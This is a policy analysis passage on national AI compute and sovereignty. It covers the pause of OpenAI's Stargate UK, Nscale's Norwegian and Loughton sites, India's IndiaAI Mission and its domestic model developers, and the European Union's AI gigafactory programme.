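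Google's memorandum is also the most specific about what Britain gets. It names the scientific tools that researchers will receive early, including AlphaGenome, a model for studying DNA, and the weather model WeatherNext. It does not define "priority", so researchers could get the tools a week early or six months early. OpenAI's memorandum is much vaguer on infrastructure. Under it, the two sides "may" explore OpenAI's participation in Growth Zones, which left OpenAI free to decide against it.

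A memorandum can still lead to a contract. After signing one with Anthropic, DSIT selected the company to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. Anthropic says the assistant will first help people find work, training and support. Any rights the British government can enforce would have to come from the contract for that work. The memorandum would not help if the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model, as it did in June 2026.

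### Stargate UK as announced

OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, just before President Trump began a state visit to Britain. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) presented it as the latest project under OpenAI for Countries and a follow-up to the July memorandum. Nscale would spread the project over several sites, including Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside that would be part of the new North East Growth Zone.

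The chips were meant to run OpenAI's models for customers that need their computing done under British jurisdiction. OpenAI's examples were critical public services, research projects, national security and regulated industries such as finance. An ordinary ChatGPT user would hardly notice where the model runs. OpenAI also promised to bring its AI training courses to Britain, which did not require a new data centre.

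OpenAI wrote that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential for 31,000 over time. The UK government's press release was more certain, describing OpenAI as "poised to be the first company" to use the thousands of chips that the government expected Nscale to install at Cobalt Park. But OpenAI had only said it would explore using the chips, so Nscale still had no committed customer there.

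The British project was small by OpenAI's standards. At Nscale's other British site, in Loughton, 50 megawatts (MW) were to power 23,040 chips, or about 2.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 8,000 chips would need around 17 MW, less than a tenth of the power for the first phase in Abu Dhabi, and 31,000 would need 67 MW. But the project would have been large compared with Britain's public computing, since Isambard-AI has about 5,400 older chips.

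Unlike the general terms of OpenAI for Countries, the British announcement did not mention investment by the partner country in Stargate's American sites. It also did not name a public body that had agreed to buy computing capacity. Several of the uses OpenAI listed were the government's own, so it was well placed to provide some of the demand. Without a government commitment to buy capacity, OpenAI would have had to find enough customers with strict location requirements by itself.

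### Four sums that are easy to confuse

The government announced so much investment that week that later headlines sometimes attached the wrong total to Stargate UK.

| Sum | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| £31 billion | A national package of planned investments, mostly by American technology companies |
| £20 billion | DSIT's estimate of further investment in the North East Growth Zone |
| £10 billion | Data centres near Blyth, also in the zone, by a company that the investment firm Blackstone owns |
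| No published price | Stargate UK, in OpenAI's announcement |

OpenAI's pause therefore did not cost Britain £31 billion, and it did not stop the zone's biggest project. Place North East's *QTS doubles down as OpenAI pauses North East data centre ambitions* reports that QTS, the Blackstone-owned developer near Blyth, confirmed its commitment after the pause. The government expected the zone to reach 1.1 gigawatts within six years, and OpenAI's first phase would have used less than 2 per cent of that.

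The £20 billion is the weakest figure. When the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asked about it under freedom of information law, DSIT replied that it was an estimate of the investment required to use the site's electricity supply, meaning the cost of building enough data centres to use all the available power. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) adds that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone.

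The government promised 5,000 jobs in the zone and later acknowledged that the developer had supplied the estimate. A minister put the number of direct jobs at 1,600, including 1,200 in construction. EuropeanPowell, a critic of the zones who advised on Spotlight's research, says this leaves 400 permanent jobs across ten data centres.

### The pause in April 2026

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, nine days after the end of the quarter in which it might have taken its first chips. It gave no date for resuming, but said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

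Ben Spencer, the Conservative science spokesman, blamed the government, saying that Labour had courted big technology companies for headlines while neglecting domestic start-ups and the basic conditions for investment. The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026) also reports DSIT's reply that it was still working with OpenAI and other companies to strengthen British compute.

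Two weeks later, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), DSIT's junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, said more bluntly that neither energy pricing nor the regulatory environment had changed since the government announced the zone. He added that Cobalt Park was talking to several alternative customers and that the programme did not depend on any single investor. He put the potential investment in all five zones at £28 billion.

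An MP then asked whether Nscale would still invest in the North East. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan did not answer because discussions with individual companies were commercially sensitive.

### Energy, copyright or money

British industrial electricity is expensive. An AI data centre costs about $40 billion per gigawatt, or $40,000 per kilowatt, including the chips. Running one kilowatt for a year takes 8,760 kilowatt-hours, so if British power costs 8 cents more per kilowatt-hour than American power, the difference is about $700 a year, or $3,500 over five years. That adds roughly 9 per cent to the cost of the site.

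That puts a British site at a disadvantage when competing with one in Texas for the same chips. But OpenAI could have worked this out in September 2025. The price of power can explain why OpenAI ranked Britain low among its projects, but not why it changed its mind in April, unless it had expected the government to bring prices down sooner. There is some evidence for that, since Narayan was still describing the zones' energy support as something the government was going to deliver.

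In its statement, OpenAI did not specify which regulation it meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identified it as the law on AI and copyright. Developers want an exception for text and data mining, which would allow them to copy published works to train models. The Action Plan had recommended a regime at least as competitive as the EU's. The law firm CMS found in its *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report* that the government had not yet begun work on the reform.

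OpenAI had reason to be disappointed, but copyright does not explain the pause well. The copyright dispute is mainly about training models, and OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run finished ones. An unresolved rule on training would not have stopped OpenAI from handling a British bank's requests on chips in Britain, though it might have discouraged the company from planning a larger site where it could also train models.

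The competing explanation is that OpenAI could not afford everything it had announced. Bloomberg reported the pause as part of an effort to rein in spending before going public. Capacity's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation* (2026) gives the same account but credits Bloomberg, so it is not independent evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* adds that OpenAI had also decided not to expand its main Stargate site in Texas and had shut down its AI video app, as it concentrated on coding and business customers.

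OpenAI also held back in Texas, which has neither British power prices nor British copyright law, and did not sign a deal for its data centre in Norway, where power is cheap. Its own finances therefore probably explain the timing better than anything the British government did, though expensive electricity may still have made Britain an easy place to cut back.

### How the deal came about

A Guardian investigation in July 2026 suggested that Stargate UK had made little progress before it was paused. The newspaper found that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park before announcing the project, according to *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026).

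According to *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, several people familiar with the preparations told the Guardian that the government had hurriedly approached Nscale and OpenAI shortly before Trump's visit and pressed them to work together at Cobalt Park. One of them said the government urgently needed a big announcement. Another said that officials had practically forced Nscale to take part, that the project never had a chance, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the blame.

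Official records are consistent with this account. The Guardian's freedom of information requests turned up no record of meetings between the local authority in North Tyneside and either OpenAI or Nscale. Only Nvidia had met the regional authority that coordinates the zone, in February 2026, five months after the announcement. When the Guardian asked OpenAI whether anyone had visited, the company resent its April statement. Nscale said that its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside but did not say who the officer had met.

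The evidence has some gaps. The sources are anonymous, and those who describe Nscale as reluctant may have wanted to protect it. A company planning to rent space in an existing building can also negotiate with the owner without contacting the council. Even so, chips due within six months required a building, a power supply and a signed customer almost immediately, and none of the partners has shown that they had all three.

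Stan also mentions an earlier Guardian investigation that found a scaffolding yard and no evidence of construction at the planned site of a supercomputer in Britain. This was evidently the site in Loughton, Essex, that Nscale had promoted as the future home of the country's largest AI supercomputer, rather than Cobalt Park. Nscale was the developer at both sites.

The government announced a project in this state despite having plenty of contact with industry. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* counted ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 and found that 84 per cent were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, in both cases after deciding to create zones in the groups' areas. Spotlight wants a pause on new zones, but its figures come from official records.

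People also moved between government and the companies. Imran Shafi, who had been DSIT's director of AI opportunities, became chief strategy officer of Nscale's British business in June 2025, three months before the Stargate announcement. Anthropic hired Clifford to lobby governments in August 2026. EuropeanPowell treats these moves as a conflict of interest. They do not prove that either man acted improperly, and DSIT published its advice on Shafi's appointment. Ministers knew the companies well and could persuade them to appear in an announcement, but this access gave ministers no way to make them build anything.

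### Norway: the tenant changes and the site stays

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway with Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. They planned a 230 MW data centre near Narvik, in the far north, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Northern Norway has plentiful hydropower and little local demand for it, so energy prices were not the problem there that they were in Britain.

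OpenAI was supposed to rent computing capacity at the site but did not sign a deal to do so. Microsoft rented 30,000 chips there, and OpenAI planned to get capacity through Microsoft. OpenAI may therefore still run its models in the planned building, but under a different contract.

The change shifts financial risk from OpenAI to Microsoft. If OpenAI had signed with Nscale, it would have owed rent for years, whether or not it needed the chips, and Nscale's lenders would have had to judge whether a company with large losses could pay. Microsoft is a much safer debtor. OpenAI can now buy computing from Microsoft as needed, depending on their terms, and has one fewer long-term obligation to explain to investors before a share sale. In return, Microsoft can charge OpenAI for acting as the intermediary.

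OpenAI's choice of this route also suggests that it objected to the commitment more than to the location, since it was still interested in computing at Narvik after it had failed to sign for the site. Whether the same was true in Britain is harder to tell, because no company took over Cobalt Park as Microsoft did the Narvik site.

If Norway wanted to attract investment and use its northern power, rent from Microsoft serves that aim as well as rent from OpenAI would have. The site no longer offers the separate benefit of a direct partnership with a frontier developer. Norway does not control the models that run there, and would not have under the original plan.

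Construction is also behind schedule. *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from October 2026 that Nscale's flagship site in Norway was six months late, with 6.4 MW running out of a planned 30 MW. The article does not name the site, but the description fits Narvik. At the project's original ratio of 2.3 kilowatts per chip, 6.4 MW is enough for about 2,800 chips. Microsoft's 30,000 chips would need around 69 MW, so even the full 30 MW could power fewer than half of them. The project will fall far short of its original target of 100,000 chips by the end of the year.

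### Loughton loses Microsoft

In September 2025, on the day Stargate UK was announced, Nscale also announced a separate agreement with Microsoft for a site in Loughton, north-east of London. The site would start with 50 MW, which Nscale could later raise to 90 MW. Its 23,040 Nvidia chips would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, and Microsoft would use them for its Azure cloud services in Britain. Nscale called this a commitment, a stronger word than OpenAI had used for Cobalt Park.

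The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the grid could not connect the site in time for its planned opening. In October, the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out. By then the authorities had told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s. The news also appeared abroad in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026), via the news agency AFP.

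The Telegraph did not give Microsoft's reason, and Microsoft declined to comment, but the wait for grid power is a fairly obvious explanation. Microsoft wanted chips in early 2027, and the data centre will have no grid power for at least three years after that. AI chips age quickly, so machines that Nscale ordered for 2027 would be well out of date before the grid could run them.

Nscale says it is still committed to the £2 billion site, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). It is looking for other sources of power and other British locations. A spokesman blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said the company's relationship with Microsoft remained strong. Microsoft has signed a letter of intent for an Nscale campus in West Virginia.

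Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to spend $45 billion on computing from Nscale over six years, and in October Nscale was preparing to raise up to $3 billion by selling shares. Anthropic and Microsoft account for about 85 per cent of Nscale's contracts, so it has strong reasons to build wherever those two want capacity and can get electricity. Although Nscale is British, it can grow very fast without adding much compute in Britain.

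Microsoft stepped in at Narvik and left Loughton within the same year, and both sites had the same developer. The most visible difference between them is power. Loughton also lies outside the five Growth Zones, so it was not entitled to the priority help with grid connections that the government offers in those zones. It is still uncertain whether that help works, but a site needs a grid connection to keep a tenant.

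### Britain's own money

Nscale's British sites have lost both announced tenants, so Britain now relies more on compute and companies that the state supports. Its measures include a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, a sovereign compute strategy and investments by the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body that backs British AI companies. Starmer's government, which drew up the Action Plan, left office in 2026, and the government's website now labels the Growth Zone paper by DSIT (2025) as the policy of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The new government will have to decide how much of the programme to continue.

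Money for hardware supports a part of the supply chain where Britain has some strength. The chip designer Arm is based in Cambridge, and OpenAI noted in its Stargate announcement that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips use Arm's designs. A larger share of that business would bring Britain income and some influence over suppliers, but it would not provide an alternative to Nvidia for several years, because a new chip needs a manufacturer and software as well as a design.

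Public compute avoids the problem that stopped Stargate UK, since the state does not have to wait for a foreign company to decide that a British site is worth funding. If hospitals, courts and the security services have work that must run in Britain, a ministry could also sign a long contract for private computing capacity, and the builder could borrow against it. The public would have to pay for that capacity even if the ministry overestimated its needs, which is the risk OpenAI chose not to take.

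However, public money does not shorten the wait for electricity, because a state-owned supercomputer in Loughton would need the same grid connection as a Microsoft one. Owning the chips also would not give Britain the right to run a closed frontier model.

The Sovereign AI Unit's investments are also meant to ensure that Britain has AI developers of its own. A public stake may help a start-up survive and give the government a say if a foreign company tries to buy it. Nscale's record suggests that this approach has a limit, because a British firm with shareholders will go abroad if its customers and electricity are there. If the unit wants its companies to train and run models in Britain, it will have to make that a condition of investment, and the companies will need British sites with enough electricity.

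## India: a domestic model programme in a market the American labs want

India's government pays Indian companies to build AI models, though hundreds of millions of people in India already use American ones. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, Google's Gemini 229 million and Anthropic's Claude 72 million. Britain had to press OpenAI to commit to a site, but the American labs want the Indian market without being pressed. India's government has to decide how much of that market to leave to them while it pays for a domestic industry.

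### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or a little over $1 billion), according to *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from PIB, the government's press office. The budget has to cover datasets, courses and start-ups as well as compute and models.

Compute takes the largest share. Private data-centre companies buy the chips and bid an hourly price for them. Approved start-ups and researchers pay part of that price, and the government pays the rest. The pool grew from 34,000 chips in May 2025 (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025) to more than 38,000 by February 2026. Users pay ₹65 an hour, or about 70 US cents. The lowest bids averaged nearly ₹115 (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer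 compute capacity to global firms*, 2026), so the state covers a little over 40 per cent.

Demand has been weaker than the government hoped. A senior official told the newspaper in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake" in India, and that suppliers would probably be free to rent their chips to foreign customers at commercial rates. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, gives the projects' approved computing time as 9.3 million chip-hours, which the whole pool could deliver in about ten days. This total probably excludes the main model builders, since the support for one of them, Sarvam, would buy more than twice that many hours at the average bid price. Even so, the other projects need only a small part of the computing capacity the Mission has arranged.

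The government is nevertheless adding 10,000 chips. This time it will buy five years of computing from the suppliers in advance and allocate it as people apply. This makes the state the committed buyer, a role OpenAI never took up at Cobalt Park. If the new bids match the earlier average, running the chips continuously for five years would cost about ₹50 billion, nearly half of the Mission's original budget, and the government would pay that even if the chips went unused.

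Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to the emphasis on compute altogether, arguing that chips get cheaper every year without Indian help and are nearly worthless within about eight years, whereas nobody else will pay to collect good data in India's many languages. This is a fair criticism of buying chips ahead of demand, but it is less convincing for the period when the Mission began, because a start-up that needed thousands of chips in 2025 could not wait until 2030 for lower prices.

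The Mission's language work builds on Bhashini, a government translation and speech platform launched in July 2022. It supports more than 36 languages and, according to PIB, has over 350 AI models and 450 active customers. Its 1.2 million downloads are few for a country of 1.4 billion, though that figure excludes people who use Bhashini through another organisation's service.

### What the selected developers have released

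More than 500 teams applied to build models, and the government had chosen 12 by February 2026. It has funded them unevenly. BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, received about ₹989 crore (over $100 million) of a ₹1,500 crore tranche (Agarwal, *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*, 2025). Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, got ₹246.72 crore in money and computing (PIB, *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution*, 2026).

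| Developer | Main releases by November 2026 | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Text models with 30 and 105 billion parameters; speech and document models | Customer service, government records, coding |
| BharatGen | Param2, with 17 billion parameters | Text in 22 Indian languages |
| Gnani | Vachana, a set of voice models | Speech in Indian languages |
| Soket | EKA-1 | Banking, financial services and cybersecurity |
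| ZenteiQ | Dhīr, with 2 and 5 billion parameters | Work with documents offline, including on phones |

Delivery has sped up since February 2026, when the Indian policy institute IMPRI put it at 15 per cent of the target (*From Proposals to Products*). EKA-1 and Dhīr were released in early November (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026), and Chariot released its Chariot-1 models on 26 November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Officials told Business Standard that several of the chosen companies, including Fractal and Tech Mahindra, need another 12 to 15 months (*Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, 2026).

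Sarvam's two text models are the clearest result of the subsidy. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained them from scratch, entirely in India and on the Mission's chips. Anyone can download them under a permissive licence.

### How good they are

An official told Business Standard that some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name a test, and a suitable one would be hard to find. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that no Indian-language benchmark has become standard among the country's developers. Sarvam reports different tests for its two models.

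IMPRI lists the larger Sarvam model as competitive with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. That is a respectable result for a small company, but OpenAI's closed models were already stronger.

The available tests do not show a domestic model having an advantage in Indian languages, where it ought to have one. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) compared Sarvam 30B with Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, a model of almost the same size, on factual questions in ten languages. Gemma won in all of them, by at least 13.5 percentage points. Its lead in the Indian languages ranged from 17 to 28 points and was widest in Hindi. A smaller Gemma model marked the answers and may have been biased towards the larger one, but the bias would have to be very large to explain these gaps.

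*IndicDBBench* (2026) tested whether models could turn an ordinary question into a working database query. Sarvam 105B managed this for 20 per cent of questions in English and an average of 13 per cent in five Indian languages. Its 7-point drop was about the same as that of two OpenAI models, so training aimed at Indian languages had not removed the disadvantage of asking in one.

These tests cover knowledge and coding, but Sarvam's business is mostly voice calls and documents. Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026) reports that in June 2026 its platform handled more than two million conversations and ten million developer requests a day, and that its voice agents had gathered information from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry. Sarvam also supplies voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system, and PIB says Sarvam's software will run on the identity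 authority's own premises. An insurer or a ministry may care more about a cheap agent that understands Odia over a bad phone line than about a model's general knowledge.

Sarvam raised $234 million from private investors in June at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The Indian IT company HCLTech agreed to provide $150 million of that, and Nvidia later added $75 million. The state may receive a stake of 1 to 2 per cent in return for the subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. A stake that small would let taxpayers benefit if Sarvam succeeds but give them very little influence over the company.

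### What the American companies offer

The labs have competed for Indian users mainly on price. In July 2025 the mobile operator Airtel began offering its 360 million customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an American AI search service. In October Google and Reliance Jio, the largest operator, began offering eligible customers 18 free months of a paid Gemini plan. From November OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription that had cost ₹399 a month, to people in India who signed up during a promotional period. OpenAI chose New Delhi for its first Indian office, and Anthropic chose Bengaluru.

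These are consumer promotions, so they bind the companies to their subscribers and give the government no rights. A lab can let an offer lapse or raise its price afterwards. Giving a product away also does not guarantee that people will pay for it later. Dhruvaraj reports that Indians spent only ₹5.8 crore on Perplexity's app between April and June 2026. They spent ₹62.2 crore on Claude's, nearly 19 times as much as a year earlier, and ₹112.8 crore on ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's total is little more than three rupees per monthly user for the quarter.

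The infrastructure plans involve much more money. PIB lists a $15 billion Google AI hub in Visakhapatnam and an $8.3 billion Amazon Web Services data centre in Maharashtra, but doesn't say how much either company has spent so far. India is short of data centres. PIB estimates that the country hosts nearly 20 per cent of the world's data but has 3 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity.

OpenAI made its largest Indian announcement around the AI Impact Summit, the first global AI summit in a developing country, which the government hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. OpenAI said it would become the first customer of a data-centre business owned by the Tata group, starting with 100 megawatts (MW) and possibly growing to a gigawatt. This is firmer wording than the promise to "explore offtake" in Britain, but it applies only to the 100 MW. A gigawatt would be more than three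 quarters of the 1,280 MW of cloud data-centre capacity that India had at the time.

The government used the same summit to showcase its own programme. Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket launched models there, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*.

### Whether free services hold back Indian developers

The government wants more people to use AI, and a free year of ChatGPT probably achieves that faster than a ministry could. But the offer makes it hard for Indian developers to charge for a rival chatbot, which leaves them less money for their next model. It also diverts user data from Indian developers to OpenAI. When someone asks a question in Tamil and then rephrases it because the answer was poor, OpenAI learns where its model fails, and it may train on the exchange, depending on the plan and the user's settings. The model then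 gets better at Tamil and attracts more Tamil speakers.

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, said at a technology conference in Bengaluru in November 2026, "We are exporting data and importing intelligence." In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), he compares this to colonial India exporting cotton and importing cloth. Sarvam would benefit if Indians stopped using ChatGPT, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

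Indian consumers spent two and a half times as much on ChatGPT's app in one quarter as Sarvam earned from all its customers in the year to March 2026. This does not show that free subscriptions caused the gap. Judging by the test results above, many people would choose a foreign model even at equal prices.

Sarvam's revenue is also some evidence against the effect, since it rose from ₹1.5 crore to ₹45.1 crore in the same year that the free offers began. The growth rate means little because Sarvam started from almost nothing, but the increase suggests that free consumer chatbots did not shut it out of its chosen market. Sarvam sells to banks, insurers and government bodies, which pay for integration and local support. If its contracts allow, it can also train on Indian speech and documents from this work that a foreign chatbot company would not see. The free offers are more likely to harm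 a start-up that wants to sell a general-purpose assistant to the public, and such a company may never grow large enough to appear in any figures.

### Copyright and the location of data

India has also considered making developers pay for the text they train on. On 8 December 2025 the government department that oversees copyright proposed a mandatory blanket licence, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, such as a book they had bought or a public web page, but would owe royalties to the copyright owners. Mondaq's *Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training* reports that owners could not opt out. Royalties would be due only once the developer launched a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid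 Licensing Model*.

The government's committee rejected both the free exception for text and data mining that large technology companies favoured and the voluntary licences that creators preferred (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing*, 2025). Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented from the committee's recommendation. The recommendation was still a proposal in May 2026, when *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (Scaria, 2026) analysed the first part of the department's working paper.

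The licence would make foreign labs pay Indian writers, but it would do little to protect Indian developers. Google and OpenAI would get the same right as Sarvam to train on Hindi newspapers. Publishers could not refuse to license their work, so they could not give an Indian company exclusive use of their archives. Start-ups would also owe royalties as soon as they began selling, when they could least afford them, though the government could ease this by setting lower rates for small firms.

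The dispute over where data is stored has been quieter. India's 2023 data protection law allows companies to send personal data abroad unless the government restricts the destination, and rules issued in November 2025 let the government order large data holders to keep specified kinds of data in the country. OpenAI has responded by offering business customers storage in India. When the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 for training on the agency's reports, the company argued that Indian courts had no jurisdiction, partly because its servers were outside India.

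Local storage would weaken that argument and make it easier for Indian authorities to inspect or seize data. But it would not keep the benefits of the data in India, because a company can store a conversation in Mumbai, train on it where the law and its contract permit, and offer the improved model worldwide.

### Use first, or models first

Some of India's most influential technologists think the country should not try to match the frontier labs. Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys and the architect of Aadhaar, has argued that India should leave the largest models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on applications and small models. The Mission's budget supports this view. All of it would pay for about one frontier training run, and the resulting model could be outdated a year later. The same money could pay for many voice services that would help farmers and patients now.

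Singh and Sengupta apply their model of sovereignty to India and take a position between the two camps. They find that India has footholds in data, computing and local norms but weaker control over models. They also warn that it lacks a coordinated way to manage models after launch, including testing updates and correcting bias. A ministry needs those skills whether its model is Indian or American, so funding them makes sense under either strategy.

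Raghavan and others reply that a country which only uses foreign models will find it harder to stop using them with every service it builds on top. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 supports that worry, though a foreign open-weight model already running on Indian machines would protect against such a withdrawal just as well as an Indian model would.

Sarvam now sells access to such foreign models too. On the day of Raghavan's speech about digital colonies, it opened Token Factory, a service that runs its own models alongside Google's Gemma and the Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM on chips in India. Critics asked why a company the state had chosen to build Indian models was selling Chinese ones, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). The government answered that Sarvam had not misused state support, and Sarvam said the service runs on chips it bought with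 private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan put more of the blame on a policy that picks companies without building an industry around them.

Customers want the strongest model they can afford, and Sarvam can earn money from them while it works on its own model with more than a trillion parameters. Customers also get Indian hosting and can switch models without rebuilding their software. But DeepSeek or Google may stop publishing weights, and India would then need people who know how to train a large model. Keeping those people employed is a better argument for Sarvam's subsidy than the hope of catching up with OpenAI.

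The government might go further and ask critical departments, including in defence, to avoid foreign frontier models completely, officials told Business Standard in November 2026. The policy is not settled. The IT ministry has also delayed a consultation paper that its minister promised on 8 October to publish within a month, citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A ban would give Indian developers the steady customers they lack and keep sensitive data in India, but it would also leave the departments that defend the country's networks with weaker tools than their attackers have.

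## The European Union's plan to build and buy its own AI capacity

The European Union wants to pay for computing capacity at home, as India does. It also wants to limit what public bodies may buy from abroad, which India has only discussed. The EU has a larger economy than Britain or India and can pass laws that bind 27 countries. But its member states run their own ministries, budgets and planning systems, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, can deliver little without them.

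### From the Draghi report to the sovereignty package

In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and central banker, argued that Europe's economy was falling behind partly because it depended on foreign technology. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026), a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, estimates that Europe imports over 80 per cent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States.

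Europe has become more dependent on foreign cloud providers. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law that Draghi had recommended. Three foreign companies hold more than 70 per cent of the market. Draghi's fairly modest advice was that Europe should keep a "foothold" where it needs sovereignty, for example in security and encryption.

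The Commission's plans have since become more ambitious. In February 2025 it launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April, covering computing, data, skills, algorithms and simpler regulation. In October, the Commission launched the Apply AI Strategy to increase the use of AI in industry and the public sector.

The Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026 turned parts of these plans into draft laws. It includes the Cloud and AI Development Act, a second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for AI in the energy sector (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that keep hospitals and power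 grids running.

The sums attached to these plans mix public money with private money that the Commission hopes to attract.

| Programme | Sum | What kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200 billion | Target for public and private money together |
| AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | EU and national funds |
| AI gigafactories | More than €20 billion | Private investment the EU expects |
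| Chips Act 2.0 | €120 billion | Estimate of public and private money together |
| New data centres | €300 billion by 2036 | Estimate of the investment needed |

The rows overlap because the gigafactories are part of InvestAI. The estimates for chips and data centres are Blancato's. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports the firmest public sum, up to €10 billion for gigafactories.

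### AI gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a data centre large enough to train frontier models. The Commission first described one as having about 100,000 advanced chips. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets a looser formal requirement of at least three to four times as many of the most advanced processors as Europe's most powerful "AI factories" have. EuroHPC JU is the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, and AI factories are its smaller centres for researchers and start-ups. If the benchmark is Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 chips, the minimum is between 72,000 and 96,000.

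Companies, public bodies and investors bid for an AI gigafactory as a consortium or through a company they set up for the project. A gigafactory may occupy one site or several, possibly in different countries. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) sets out plans for up to seven gigafactories in at least seven member states.

The EU and national governments will be the winning bidders' first committed customers for computing time. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, a country that pledged money owes nothing if no gigafactory is selected there, though it may choose to support one elsewhere. Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories* reports that the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, is helping bidders prepare projects that banks will finance, and may lend money itself.

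The budget looks small for seven sites. At the 2.2 kilowatts per chip planned for Loughton and $40 billion per gigawatt, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would cost almost $9 billion, and seven would cost about $62 billion. The EU expects about €30 billion from public and private sources combined, roughly half that amount and not much more than the cost of Stargate UAE alone. Unless private investors put in far more than the €20 billion minimum, the EU will get fewer or smaller gigafactories. Most of the public money will also come late, from the long-term EU budget that starts in 2028.

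By early December 2026 the EU had not selected any gigafactories. An informal call had drawn 77 proposals, with possible sites in ten countries, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU had planned to open the formal call in February 2026 or later, and opened it on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November. A week before that deadline, it gave bidders in the first of two lots until 4 February 2027, because some member states needed more time to approve their contributions. Bidders in the second lot had until 3 December. Those who had already bid had to resubmit.

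EuroHPC JU had expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites operating within 18 months. The first lot now closes in February, so most of 2028 may pass before a European company can train a model in a gigafactory. Until then, European companies can apply for time on the EU's 12 existing supercomputers and in its 19 AI factories.

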